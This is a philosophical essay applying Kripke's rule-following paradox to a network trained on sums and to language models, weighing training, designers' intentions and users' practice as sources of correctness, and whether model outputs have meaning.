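The two engineers intended different things, and Kripke thought that for a machine the designer's intention settles the matter, because physics alone doesn't determine whether the machine is malfunctioning. Ramos-Díaz (2026), in *A New Problem for Naturalizing Logico-Mathematical Knowledge?*, develops Kripke's point with a wire that passes on up to ten voltage pulses and gives no output for more than ten. We take the wire for a limited device that returns whatever number it receives. On an imaginary Twin Earth, people take the same wire for a perfect device that computes a quus-like function, which gives 0 for numbers beyond the wire's limit.

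Ramos-Díaz argues that if physical facts don't exclude either of two incompatible rules, a purely physical device would follow both at once, which is absurd. Since people do follow definite mathematical rules, he concludes that they must have abilities that go beyond the physical. But if physical facts don't exclude either rule, the device might follow neither and simply pass on pulses. His argument also depends on the premise that people's own rules are determinate, which Kripke's sceptic denies.

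The narrower claim about machines is more plausible. In the invented case, the engineer wanted sums, so the rule is addition, and both 124 and 96 are mistakes. 124 is a mistake even though the training set contained it, because the training set was a poor means to what she wanted. If she had put the wrong answers in deliberately, to find out whether a network would learn them, the rule would be $q$ and 124 would be right. The data, the weights and the outputs could be the same in both cases.

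That is how people ordinarily talk about artefacts, and it explains why a manufacturer can recall a product that works as its blueprint specifies. But Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes it true that the engineer wanted sums and not quums, so appealing to designers moves the question from the network to a person. Designers' intentions may also be too vague. Nobody who trains a language model on web pages has a separate intention for every task it turns out to perform. The designers probably want its arithmetic to be right, but they may have no view on whether "the next prime minister" in an answer refers to the one after this year's election or the one after that.

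### The practice of the people who use the outputs

In the solution he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf, Kripke conceded that no fact about the adder makes her mean addition, and he compared this to Hume's treatment of causes. He asked instead when people are entitled to say that someone means addition, and how saying so is useful to them. A teacher says it of a pupil once the pupil's answers agree with the teacher's often enough and the teacher can understand the remaining errors. A grocer who accepts a customer as someone who can add expects her to get the same total as he does. If she starts answering 5 to every long sum, he stops treating her as someone who can add.

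Kripke's account describes when people accept or reject a claim about meaning, rather than defining a function. He rejected the theory that the correct answer is whatever most people would give, because that would be dispositionalism about a whole community, and a community's dispositions also cover only finitely many cases.

Users who want sums will check some of the invented network's answers against their own and reject 124. Since its answers match theirs in about 95 per cent of cases, they will probably say that it adds but has a fault. But a shop might take a pound off the total price of two items whenever the first price ends in 8 and the second is odd. Its staff could use the same network to work out what customers owe, and they would be right to accept 124. The output would then stand for the price after the discount rather than a sum.

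| Source of the standard | Rule | 124 for 68 + 57 | 125 for 68 + 57 | 96 for 40 + 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as selection | $q$ | correct | mistake | mistake |
| Engineer who wanted sums | addition | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Users who want sums | addition | mistake | correct | mistake |
| Shop with the discount | $q$ | correct | mistake | mistake |

Every source counts 96 as a mistake, so they all agree that a network can make mistakes. Their verdicts on 124 differ, but they are compatible if we say which standard we mean. On 124, the network does what training shaped it to do, but not what the engineer wanted. An engineer told only that the network "made a mistake" doesn't know whether to look for a fault in the weights or in the data.

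Of the three, selection is the best candidate for a standard that belongs to the network itself, because it depends on how the network got its weights and not on what anyone now wants from it. Use is the best candidate for settling what the outputs stand for. The engineer's intentions matter a great deal at first, but they can stop mattering if everyone who uses the network uses it for something else.

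Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, extends the appeal to users to cover language models in general. On his account, only the people who receive an output enforce standards of correctness, only people can be held accountable, and an output has practical standing only if people take it up. He therefore regards a "hallucination", a fluent but false answer, as text that nobody is entitled to rely on rather than as a failure of the model's reasoning.

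Fenoglio's account fits how users and the shop's staff treat 124, but it is less clear about outputs that nobody checks. If the network answers 124 and no one reads it, no receiver has enforced anything. It seems better to say that people's practice of adding already makes 124 the wrong sum, and that checking reveals the error. Also, a training program enforces a standard every time it changes the weights, even if no one looks at the individual answers. Fenoglio could reply that people chose the program and remain responsible for it. That would be a reason to hold them accountable, but training would still change what the network does.

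### Does meaning involve obligations?

Kripke wrote that the relation between what someone means and what she then says is "normative, not descriptive". On one reading, meaning creates obligations, so someone who means addition by "plus" *ought* to answer 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, whatever else she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this would put meaning in the same position as morality, and some philosophers compare Kripke's sceptic to those who doubt that there are moral facts. Daniel Whiting defends a milder version, in which meaning permits correct uses of a word and forbids incorrect ones, but other considerations can override these norms.

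Critics such as Kathrin Glüer, Åsa Wikforss and Anandi Hattiangadi accept only the weaker requirement, that words have conditions of correct use. Someone might lie to a rival that 68 plus 57 is 5. On the critics' view, she has said something false and may have done something wrong, but she hasn't broken a rule about the meaning of "plus", because the lie depends on the word having its usual meaning. A normativist can answer that she broke the rule and had a reason to, which Whiting's version allows. It is hard to find a case that both sides would describe the same way and that would settle the dispute.

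Claudine Verheggen holds one of the positions in between. On her view, meaning gives a speaker reasons to act only if the speaker has certain aims, but this connection to reasons is essential to meaning. Ordinary facts have such a connection only by accident. For example, rain gives someone a reason to take an umbrella if she wants to stay dry, but it would still be rain if nobody minded getting wet.

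The critics' weaker notion seems to be enough for networks. A thermometer that shows 19 degrees in a room at 21 is wrong, though it has no obligation to be right. An answer of 124 can be wrong as a sum in the same sense. If the normativists are right, a network can't mean anything by its answers unless it can be under an obligation, and it is hard to see how this one could be. The obvious obligations belong to people, such as the engineer who sells the network as a calculator.

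Reiland argues that Kripke's demand for guidance applies to word meaning but not to states that represent something. A person normally uses a word with its meaning intentionally, so an account of word meaning has to show how the meaning guides her. Having a state that represents something can't always be an intentional act, because acting intentionally already requires such states. If Reiland is right, the absence of guidance inside a network is no objection to the claim that its states represent numbers, but it could still be an objection to the claim that the network means 125 by "125".

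Hannah Ginsborg looks for the minimum that would distinguish a speaker from an automaton. She thinks a person who continues a series must be disposed to give the next number and must also take that answer to be appropriate, in a basic sense that doesn't depend on knowing a rule. The invented network has only the disposition. A language model often adds that its answer is correct, but it produces that statement the same way it produces the answer, so the statement is weak evidence that it takes the answer to be appropriate.

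### Do the outputs of language models mean anything?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that they don't. Hattiangadi is one of the critics who deny that meaning creates obligations, and the argument here doesn't rely on them. It has two premises:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind it.
2. Language models can't plausibly have these intentions.

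The case for the first premise begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is the flying kind of bat, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she means that kind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say her statement was false. If so, the kind of bat she meant determined what she said, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret her otherwise. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make the same point about "She was wearing her red glasses", said after a sentence about two women, and about "tall", which needs a comparison group.

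They then extend the argument to all words. Any string of sounds or letters could have belonged to many different languages, and the conventions that give it a meaning in one of them are arbitrary. "Boot" is footwear in Canada but can also be part of a car in Britain. They argue that the speaker's intention determines which conventions apply on a given occasion, within the limits of what her audience could be expected to understand.

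Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, and also Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, have suggested that a model could refer to things by deferring to the people whose words it learned from. Most people can refer to Aristotle only in this way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deference still requires intentions. If Sita only overhears the remark about the bat and repeats it, the original speaker's intention determines what her report means. A model has learned from millions of people who used "bat" in both senses, and it isn't clear which of them it would be deferring to.

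They also reject the proposal that relations among a model's own concepts could give its words meaning. The example of the six patterns supports their view, at least for content about particular numbers. All the relations among A to F are the same whether the network adds modulo 6 or multiplies modulo 7, so those relations can't determine which numbers the patterns stand for.

A better reply is that the intentions needn't be the model's own. A station's display may show a delay that nobody typed in, and the announcement has a meaning because of how people set up the display and how passengers read it. When a user asks for 68 + 57, the question already determines what an answer of "125" is about. Hattiangadi and Schoubye come close to allowing this, since they set aside cases in which an output gets its interpretation from the user's prompt. They also accept that people can learn true things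 from a model's outputs. This leaves them with the conclusion that the model doesn't mean anything by its words independently of the people around it, which is still a substantial claim, but weaker than the one in their paper's title.

Models might also have states that play the same role as Sita's intention. Suppose a model writes "A bat is stuck in the window", and one of its internal states determines whether it goes on to mention wings or a handle. If a researcher could change the continuation by swapping this state, the state would select between the two senses of "bat" much as Sita's intention does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask what makes that state about animals or sports equipment. Kripke's sceptic asks the same question about Sita's intention, and as Boghossian pointed out, the sceptical argument applies to anything with content. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument therefore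 separates people from models only if people's intentions have determinate content and a model's states couldn't get theirs in the same way.

Fenoglio reaches a related conclusion without relying on intentions. He thinks following a rule means having a position in a practice where others can challenge what one does and hold one to account. Models don't have such a position, and he argues that no improvement in their behaviour would give them one. In his view, experiments in which models report on their own internal states with limited reliability show causes and effects, not commitments. He leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position.

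This makes the claim hard to refute, as he acknowledges, but also uninformative about the networks themselves. His account does not distinguish a network that adds perfectly from one that prints random digits. Many people who ask whether a network has learned a rule want to make that distinction, which has to be based on the networks' outputs and internal workings.

Kripke was more permissive about isolation. He held that when we say Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, follows a rule, we take him into our community and judge him by the criteria we apply to each other. Users do something similar when they say that a network adds. Fenoglio can point out that we could ask a rescued Crusoe to defend his sums and blame him for careless ones, whereas people who find a fault in a network complain to the company that made it.
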